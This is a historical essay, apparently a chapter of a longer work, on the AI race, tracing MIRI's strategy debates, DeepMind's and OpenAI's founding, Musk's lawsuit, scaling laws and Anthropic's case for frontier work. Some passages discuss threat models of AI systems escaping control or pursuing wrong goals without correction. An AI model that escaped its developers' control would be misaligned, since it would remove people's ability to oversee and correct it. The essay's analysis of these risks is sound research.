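Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research where cutting corners gains little. In his book, Bostrom added that collaboration should begin early, while nobody knows who would benefit most from it.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the winner takes everything. The economist Robin Hanson had challenged that idea in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, asking what could convince an investor that a firm had even a tiny chance of dominating most industries at once. If many firms share the gains from AI, finishing second is still worth something, and there is less reason to take risks.

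The second assumption is that safety slows a team down. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, doubted this in *Superintelligence 28*, another part of the reading guide. He wrote that customers might reward careful companies and that AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. The method later used to train chatbots to follow instructions partly supported his view, but it is weak evidence about precautions such as delaying a release, which take time and add nothing a customer would notice.

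The model also ranks the teams without specifying when the winner finishes, so it can't show that a race brings AI sooner. Every team in it has the same values and prospects, so it can't represent a founder who enters the race because the other teams are careless.

### Whether a slower economy would help

Much AI progress depends on factors other than a race to build AI, such as cheaper computers and a richer economy that can pay for more researchers. In June 2013, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether this made economic growth bad news in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stands for Friendly AI). He had grown up believing that growth was one of the best things that could happen to people, and AI aside, he still believed it.

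Yudkowsky argued that safety research is harder to divide among researchers than other AI work. Suppose that building AI takes 1,000 years of work, which researchers can split freely, while a theory of safe AI takes 20 discoveries that must be made in order, each needing a year. With 40 AI researchers, AI arrives after 25 years, five years after the theory is ready. If a richer economy pays for 80 researchers, AI arrives after twelve and a half years, and the theory is seven and a half years late, however many people work on it. Yudkowsky also thought that dangerous AI would benefit more from raw computing power than safe AI would.

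He wrote, "I wish I had more time, not less," and said he would prefer worlds where the default deadline was 2055 instead of 2035, though thirteen years earlier he had wanted to hurry. He was asking whether a good person should take up or avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He wasn't proposing that anyone try to slow it, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky. He had held back from writing up some ideas for raising growth because he was reluctant to try anything that would leave everyone worse off if it worked.

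Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who was doing mathematical research with MIRI, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that for the argument to matter, the type of AI must soon determine how the whole future goes. A theory of stable goals must make the difference, and the main difficulty in developing it must be that the steps have to be done in order. A little extra growth must also noticeably change how much work people do in parallel. He gave none of these claims more than even odds, and all of them together less than one percent. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event, even a moon landing, look impossible by splitting it into enough steps. Multiplying his own odds for the steps he considered relevant gives a probability between a half and two-thirds.

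Christiano also argued in favour of growth. He said it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including science and better government, but speeds up wars and accidents less, so a faster-growing world should reach any given level of technology after fewer wars. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete story in which such benefits arrive before the damage from computer science. Christiano offered a few, such as somebody correctly deciding to delay running an AI, but he thought breaking a broad effect into specific stories was a poor way to judge it. Yudkowsky said afterwards that the debate had made him question his conclusion but not reject it.

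The following year, Christiano (2014) argued in *On progress and prosperity* against the common view that progress will keep being good for humanity because it always has been. He accepted that better technology clearly improves life for the people who have it. But he argued that growth must eventually reach physical limits, and that people living long after that will be about equally well off whether getting there took a century more or less. In his example, magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make the next hundred years much more pleasant, but after that the same events would happen, only a century sooner.

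Faster progress would still matter in the long run if it helped people survive dangers whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroids. Christiano thought these were rare and that nearly all the risk came from technology itself, where progress hastens the problems almost as much as the solutions. He concluded that differential progress matters about ten times as much as progress in general. Faster AI would greatly benefit people alive now, but he wrote that understanding where AI was heading was probably more important.

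By 2014, neither of them thought that general progress was a good way to improve the distant future. They still disagreed about whether growth helps safety research less than it helps capabilities, and neither had any data on it. Yudkowsky's position depends on what safety research is like. If it is mostly mathematics that people can do at any time, slower growth gives them more time to do it. If it requires studying capable models, as Amodei now argues, extra years before those models exist are worth much less.

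### MIRI turns to mathematics

At the beginning of 2013, MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, moved its focus from strategy to technical research in mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript that MIRI summarised in January 2014, records the reasons. In it, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about their plans. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then both academic researchers, raised objections.

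Yudkowsky's reason was that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI should. Muehlhauser added that other groups, including Bostrom's institute, now did the strategy work and community-building that had taken up much of MIRI's time, and that technical problems attracted more able people and more interest from universities. He also expected that trying to design safe systems would be the only way to learn some strategic facts, such as how close a nearly correct design might be to one whose results would be worse than human extinction.

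The plan could work only if there was enough time and the right people finished first. Yudkowsky had little hope of making a careless project's AI safe by giving the project results shortly before it destroyed the world. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser expected the quickest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which was nothing like what MIRI wanted to design. If that route succeeded first, MIRI's mathematics would probably be of little use.

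Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built into an AI from the beginning. He said that the more safety research people did, the later they could add safety to a system. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together, because a badly designed AI could misunderstand the world and fail before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that although safety requires competence, a competent AI can still be unsafe. An AI with false beliefs will make failed predictions that it can learn from, but an AI with the wrong goals gets no such correction, because no observation can contradict a goal.

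Steinhardt also expected companies to have good reasons to work out how to give AI complicated goals. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, and Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years," Yudkowsky said. Four years later Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg and others published a paper on training AI systems from human judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Yudkowsky's forecast that nobody would be trying was badly wrong, although the method doesn't resolve his worry about superintelligence.

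### A company to build it

Two years after telling Yudkowsky that the careful group would arrive second, Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. It aimed to build general AI, a goal few companies then took seriously.

Legg was open about the danger. In a written interview on LessWrong in 2011, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He said the chance of it causing human extinction soon afterwards might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered diseases. He also feared that large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

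DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through the risk communities. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which gave them a way to meet Peter Thiel. By Hassabis's account, he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and came back the next day to describe the company. Thiel's venture fund invested. So did Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn has said he invested largely to influence the company's attitude to safety from inside. Musk also bought shares, and said in 2014 that he did so more to keep an eye on AI than to make a return.

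If Armstrong and colleagues' model had existed in 2010, it would have counted against founding DeepMind, because in the model each additional team gives every team more reason to cut corners on safety. The founders and investors could have answered that somebody was going to build general AI, and that a team which took the risk seriously would make the race safer by leading it. The model can't test that argument because its teams are all alike. The argument also depends on the careful team keeping control of its own decisions, which was harder to guarantee after Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

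Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The sale had some advantages for safety. DeepMind no longer had to raise money, and its researchers joined a company that was already doing a lot of AI research instead of competing with it, which is roughly the kind of merger that improves safety in the model. Google also promised the founders that it would not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it.

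Nobody outside Google could enforce the conditions of the sale, and the people who had asked for them now worked for Google. The company never published the board's membership. By later accounts the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. In February 2025 Google dropped a separate public promise from 2018 not to build AI for weapons, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

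Google's purchase of DeepMind also failed to limit the number of groups racing to build general AI. Musk and Altman didn't want Google to build it first, and in 2015 they helped start OpenAI.

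## 2015 to 2019: OpenAI is founded as a safer competitor

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made many of their emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI released in its own defence.

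Earlier in 2015 Altman had argued for regulation. His blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that it might remove people without hating them, because they were in the way of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), he asked governments to look out for groups training such systems and to make companies show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, he suggested, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. Altman got advice on drafts from Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who had been arguing about AI risk for years.

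By June he had put the lab ahead of the rules. He told Musk that a planned letter on regulation should wait until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. The founders' case for it comes down to three premises:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. Without a new competitor, Google would probably build it first, and that would be dangerous.
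3. AI is safer in many hands than under one owner.

### Whether anyone could stop AI, and whether Google would win

Altman's own posts weaken the claim that nobody could stop AI. He thought superhuman AI was probably decades away and expected a well-funded group to build it, probably with US companies involved. He also noted that most large companies and venture investors don't want to break major laws. A regulator would therefore have had few organisations to watch and plenty of time to prepare, a much easier job than policing the small teams Yudkowsky had imagined in 2000. No government was considering a ban in 2015, and a ban might well have failed. But even if nobody could have stopped AI for good, somebody might have slowed it down, and Altman did not address that possibility in his email.

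Google had far more resources than OpenAI, but that did not mean it was close to building general AI. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a researcher OpenAI had hired from Google, estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, compared with OpenAI's 600. Musk had earlier guessed, in February 2016, that DeepMind's chance of building general AI would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Sutskever correctly replied the same day that nobody could build it yet because the field lacked key ideas.

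The emails contain much less about why it would be bad if Google won. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to create a dictatorship. None of them gave any evidence about Hassabis's intentions. OpenAI's founders had good reason to doubt that DeepMind's ethics board would restrain Google, but there was the same reason to doubt any promise they made about themselves.

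OpenAI's founding also made the competition fiercer, starting on launch day. That day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The next day OpenAI gave its founding staff another $100,000 each. This was an early sign of the kind of rivalry that makes an extra team dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though bidding for researchers isn't the same as cutting corners on safety.

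### Whether to share the methods

At the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what OpenAI gave away. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would hold the occasional bad actor in check. He added that nothing could counter a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

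Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that this assumed somebody could control such an AI. He compared OpenAI to people so afraid of one country monopolising the atom bomb that they mail instructions for building one to every household, even though a mistake in building it would blow up the hemisphere. He also imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence and publishes the principles before testing is finished, Dr. Amoral can download them and start building one immediately.

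The disagreement is about which danger is greater. If the greater danger is that one owner will use a controllable AI to dominate everyone else, publishing the methods helps, because other people can build AIs of similar strength and resist. This works as long as defenders can keep up with attackers and nobody gets too far ahead while the others are copying.

If the greater danger is instead an AI that its makers can't control, each additional developer adds another chance for something to go wrong. If each has a 5 percent chance of carelessly starting a system that escapes control, and one escape is enough for a catastrophe, twenty developers acting independently create a 64 percent risk. Publication also lets the least careful developer decide when to go ahead.

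Alexander thought loss of control was likely, in part because he expected AI to improve very suddenly. He wrote that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but humans took only a few tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Once an AI was as intelligent as a cow, he argued, more hardware might quickly make it smarter than people, and developers would learn little about the later system from testing the cow-level one. So far, AI has taken years to move through the range of human ability, with several companies at similar levels. This is closer to what OpenAI's founders expected. Slower progress gives developers more time for testing, though careless developers may not use it.

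Alexander also treated rule by one company as a minor problem compared with extinction, and wrote that he would more or less accept Google taking over the world. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction has much more reason to favour openness. Alexander suspected that OpenAI's founders knew all these objections and had acted out of desperation, because careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected.

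Nick Bostrom took a more qualified position in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", a paper he circulated in 2016. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good. He also thought sharing source code and scientific results would probably benefit people in the short term, but that near the arrival of advanced AI it could shrink the leader's lead until the leader had no time for any precaution that caused a delay. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, because in it a leader whose hostile rivals have copied everything would fall behind if it took any precautions.

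### What the founders said in private

The founders had never intended to publish everything. In June 2015 Altman told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to release. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. His promise to Levy in December was therefore broader than his plan.

On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever accepted that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous developer if AI improved suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit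 from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still wanted to share everything in the short term to help with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup."

This was three weeks after the launch. In March, Brockman drafted and Musk approved a reply telling a *Wired* fact-checker that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology. The founders had planned for their retreat from openness from the start, so it doesn't show that experience changed their minds. In the meantime, openness helped them attract researchers whom Google could pay far more.

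### Influence for 30 million dollars

Some people in the AI risk communities decided to work with OpenAI instead of opposing it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its head, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership, and the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, to bring more benefit than the work the grant would fund.

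The grant was very large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each. The grant could have funded both for fifteen years, although they might not have been able to use the money well. Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties gave Karnofsky good information about OpenAI but made it harder for him to judge the lab impartially.

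The emails contain one sign of this influence. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Altman reported that the idea had "irked" Karnofsky, who had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for another eighteen months, though probably more because of a quarrel among the founders. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, and his seat gave Open Philanthropy a say in how that company would work.

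### The cost of keeping up

The founders had announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had insisted on that figure, arguing that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and had promised to cover whatever others didn't give. But as a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to an OpenAI blog post that Fortune (2024) reported.

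Computing then became much more expensive. Sutskever explained in June 2017 that a large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments at the same time, but not much bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of chips work together on one experiment, so the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked for 5,000 GPUs, which would cost about $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run, and warned that spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

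He was in a hurry to raise money partly because he expected success soon. In 2017, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might produce AGI if researchers had the right algorithm. Robotics wasn't solved by 2020.

Musk, Sutskever and Brockman agreed that summer that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, but they fell out over who would control a company. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected to lose it quickly as the board grew. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told him that his plan could give him absolute control of AGI, and that a lab founded to prevent a dictatorship shouldn't create a way for one of its founders to become a dictator. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being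 chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He rejected a proposal to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency, which had also worried some of OpenAI's safety staff. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it with car sales. Karpathy added that a lab that lacked the money to compete with Google but still published its research might be making things worse by giving Google free ideas. Musk agreed and left OpenAI's board in February.

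### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that addressed the fear of a race. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Brockman had given the reason in an email to Musk that January, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI would typically make the switch if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

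This promise makes sense in the race model, because the leader has no reason to cut corners if the runner-up will join it. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success. Its founders had spent three years describing DeepMind, the most likely winner, as a potential dictator, so they could easily have decided that the promise didn't apply to it. Keeping the promise would also mean that OpenAI had to stop competing when winning was most valuable.

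In the charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the frontier because, it said, "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to influence AGI's effect on society. It warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, which turned a view Sutskever had held privately in 2016 into official policy.

OpenAI first acted on that warning in a prominent way in February 2019, with a language model called GPT-2. It described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

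OpenAI had justified openness as a way to keep any one owner from having too much power, but with GPT-2 it worried about too many people having access. Both concerns differ from the loss of control that Alexander feared, which GPT-2 was far too weak to cause. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, but it can also be defended as practice for more dangerous models, since OpenAI could learn how to withhold a model while mistakes would still do little harm. From the following month, however, OpenAI had investors, which makes it hard to tell whether it then kept results private for safety or for profit.

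### A company with a cap on profits

Musk wrote to his former colleagues in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell shares in its future profits. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk said OpenAI would need "many billions of dollars" for computing and staff, and hadn't been able to raise that much as a nonprofit.

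The nonprofit's board would control the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake. The founders expected AGI to make OpenAI one of the most successful investments in history, and the cap would matter only if it did.

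Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Three years earlier, it had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. The most serious test of the board's control came in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

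### What the lawsuit has established

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had given $38 million into a business that enriched them. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before a trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust had ever existed. She also saw evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

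The trial in spring 2026 was decided on whether Musk had sued too late. OpenAI argued that he had, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and its for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, as the Daily Journal reported. On May 18 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

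The ruling therefore left open whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise and what anyone's motives were. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival project. The case did produce documents, but they need to be read with care because each party chose emails that helped it, and the two sides were competing by then. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and in its counterclaims OpenAI (2025) accused him of trying to seize the technological lead for himself.

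Even so, the emails are fairly convincing evidence that fear of Google drove the founding. Altman's first message is the weakest evidence, since he was asking for help from Musk, who was rich and already worried about AI. But in February 2016, Musk told Brockman in a private discussion of salaries that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he had no obvious reason to pretend. Early employees also gave up money to join. OpenAI paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while a Google researcher Brockman hoped to hire was earning $765,000 in cash and shares.

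From 2017, the need for capital explains more of what happened, including the for-profit talks, Musk's departure and the formation of the company in 2019. OpenAI needed the capital because it had decided to compete. MIRI could study AI safety on $1 million a year, but a lab that meant to match Google's computing power needed billions. Personal gain also mattered, at least for a while. In their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't challenged Musk over control. People rarely invent such confessions, so this one deserves more weight than either side's claims in court about the other's greed.

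By the end of 2019, OpenAI had given up full openness and a purely nonprofit structure, but it still held that a safety-minded lab had to be at the frontier. Amodei and the colleagues who left in 2020 to found Anthropic kept that belief.

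## 2018 to 2022: Anthropic is founded, and researchers dispute whether safety work speeds up AI

In 2016 Ilya Sutskever thought nobody could build general AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Four years later, OpenAI had evidence that a lab could make steady progress, at least on language models, by spending more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) measured how much better models predicted text as they grew. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, led the research with Sam McCandlish, and Dario Amodei guided it. Four of the paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic.

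### Progress that money could buy

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Researchers score the model by its loss, *L*, which is the average of −ln *q* over many tokens, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

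Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When nothing else was in short supply, the loss followed three simple curves:

- *L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters.
- *L* = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095, where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *L* = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050, where *C* is the computing used, in days of work by a machine that does 10^15 operations per second.

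*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the small exponents mean diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5 percent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or a million times as much computing. But modest reductions in loss can matter a lot. At 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 2.3, so the model typically assigns the right token, out of some 50,000, a probability of about 10 percent. At 175 billion parameters, the loss is 1.6 and the probability is about 20 percent.

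The curves also held as computing power varied by a factor of 100 million, and they hardly changed when the researchers altered a model's shape. They showed no sign of levelling off, although Kaplan and colleagues expected that they eventually would. The researchers recommended that a lab with ten times the computing power make its model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI tested this within months with GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than the biggest model in the study.

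In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that part of the advice was wrong, and that models and training text should grow at about the same rate. This fits the view in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that a scaling law is a local fit to data, not a universal theorem. The correction did not discourage spending, since it showed labs how to get better models from the same amount of computing. A bigger limitation for anyone worried about safety was that the curves predicted only loss, not when a model would be able to write software or help make a weapon.

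The result made a very expensive training run a fairly predictable investment for people who wanted more capable AI. It also meant that people who feared AI had to consider that it might arrive sooner, and that experiments on small models might teach them little about the models that mattered.

Safety concerns had helped produce the result, which gave AI labs a reason to spend more. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic later published, its co-founders recall doing the scaling work on a safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. They thought forecasting AI progress would help others take safety seriously. They also say they made language models bigger because the small ones weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback.

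### Why the group left OpenAI

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. In a Fortune interview, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group had believed two things more strongly than most people at OpenAI. One was that models would keep improving almost without limit as they were given more computing power. The other was that scaling alone wouldn't determine a model's values, so a lab also needed alignment research. OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, so it can hardly have doubted the first belief. Disagreement over safety, and over whom to trust with it, must explain more of the departure.

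There were personal quarrels too. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, drawing on Keach Hagey's reporting, describes Amodei trying to minimize Greg Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei also felt that OpenAI had denied him recognition and left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. His sister Daniela, another co-founder, describes leaving more positively. "We were running towards something versus running away from something," she told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). But in *Building Anthropic*, one of the founders says they felt they couldn't continue their work at OpenAI.

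According to the same conversation, one co-founder was reluctant to leave, partly because it wasn't clear that more AI labs would be good for the world, and argued for a long time for a nonprofit that would do only safety research. That idea failed because they needed capital, as had happened at OpenAI. The founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive but doesn't rule out ambition.

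Anthropic's early funding came from people who feared AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind to influence its attitude to safety, led the first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. Anthropic announced that its goal was research to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them (quoted in software researcher Andy Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*), so a careful reader could tell that it meant to advance capabilities.

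### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic gave its full reasoning two years later, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company predicts that AI may have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, perhaps within a decade, and admits that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It would prefer this change to take centuries, but says it has to prepare for the faster change it expects.

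Anthropic gives four reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models:

1. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles and then learns from the criticism.
3. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
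4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

All four are reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but they don't show that those researchers had to build the models themselves. In principle an existing lab could have given them access, though the founders had tried working inside such a lab and given up on it. The first reason could also support waiting. If the worst problems appear only near human level, experiments on the models of 2021 would have missed them, and a company could have waited until models near that level existed before racing to build its own. Anthropic answers that a research organisation takes time to build and needs practice at putting safety research into real systems.

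The company also said what it would do if alignment proved very easy, moderately hard or practically impossible. In the last case, its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods don't work and "sound the alarm", so that the world could stop dangerous AI. It warned that this case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. To sound the alarm, the company would have to announce that its main product should not exist, after years of raising money to make it.

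Anthropic conceded that its work on AI might bias its forecasts, but Matuschak complained in his notes on the essay that it didn't explain how it would resist financial incentives (Matuschak, in *Anthropic*). He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a claim to resist them needed a long justification. He also found nothing on whether other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research, which Amodei later addressed with his argument about a race to the top.

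### Whether Anthropic promised to hold back

Anthropic showed restraint at first. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used Claude for safety research and kept it from the public until March 2023, when, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. Holding Claude back is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its statements are, because the delay let OpenAI launch first and become widely known.

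Some people concluded that Anthropic had a standing policy of not pushing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen came away from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 believing that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei also left Moskovitz thinking that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

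In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, saying that it set new industry benchmarks and that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most common tests. Several people on LessWrong accused Anthropic of breaking its word, or of letting investors and recruits believe something false because that helped the company.

Others disputed that Anthropic had made such a promise or broken it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that before he joined he had never thought the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. He had understood its strategy as advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research while thinking carefully about releases. He added that the company had since put its commitments in its responsible scaling policy, which ties training and release to safeguards. Another defender pointed out that Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests,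 except one of graduate-level science, and did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. These replies came from individuals, and commenters were still asking Anthropic itself to say whether it meant to push the frontier.

No public commitment has turned up, and even *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which is critical of the company, says there was no "hard public commitment". But Gwern and Moskovitz, who are very different people, heard much the same thing, and Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 matched it. Most likely Amodei described a real intention, and the company dropped it without telling those who had relied on it, perhaps after ChatGPT made AI far more competitive. Whether he misled anyone depends on his exact words, which nobody has published. Gwern, who sometimes shared ideas with Anthropic, said he should have read its policy more carefully and would probably stop sharing ideas with it for a while.

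### When a careful entrant lowers the risk

A simple calculation shows what people had to believe to support Anthropic's founding. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if other companies lead and a 10 percent chance if the careful company does. Joining the race gives the careful company a 30 percent chance of leading, but it also hastens everyone and so adds *x* percentage points to the risk, whoever leads. If the company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it enters, the risk is

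0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 + *x* = 17 + *x*.

Entry therefore helps only if *x* is below 3 points. In general, *x* must be smaller than the chance of leading multiplied by the difference in risk between the two kinds of leader. The limit moves a lot when the other assumptions change:

| Change to the assumptions | Entry helps if *x* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3 points |
| The careful company's chance of leading is 10 percent | 1 point |
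| The careful company is barely safer, with an 18 percent risk | 0.6 points |
| Rivals copy its practices, so their risk falls to 18 percent | 4.4 points |
| Its founders leave a rival less careful, so rivals' risk rises to 22 percent | 1.6 points |

People disagreed about nearly all of these inputs. A 30 percent chance of leading would have looked high for a start-up with $124 million. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thought by November 2026 that Anthropic might well lead, but by less than a month. A lead that short would leave little time for extra precautions. CA23 also thought Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which counts in its favour even when it isn't ahead.

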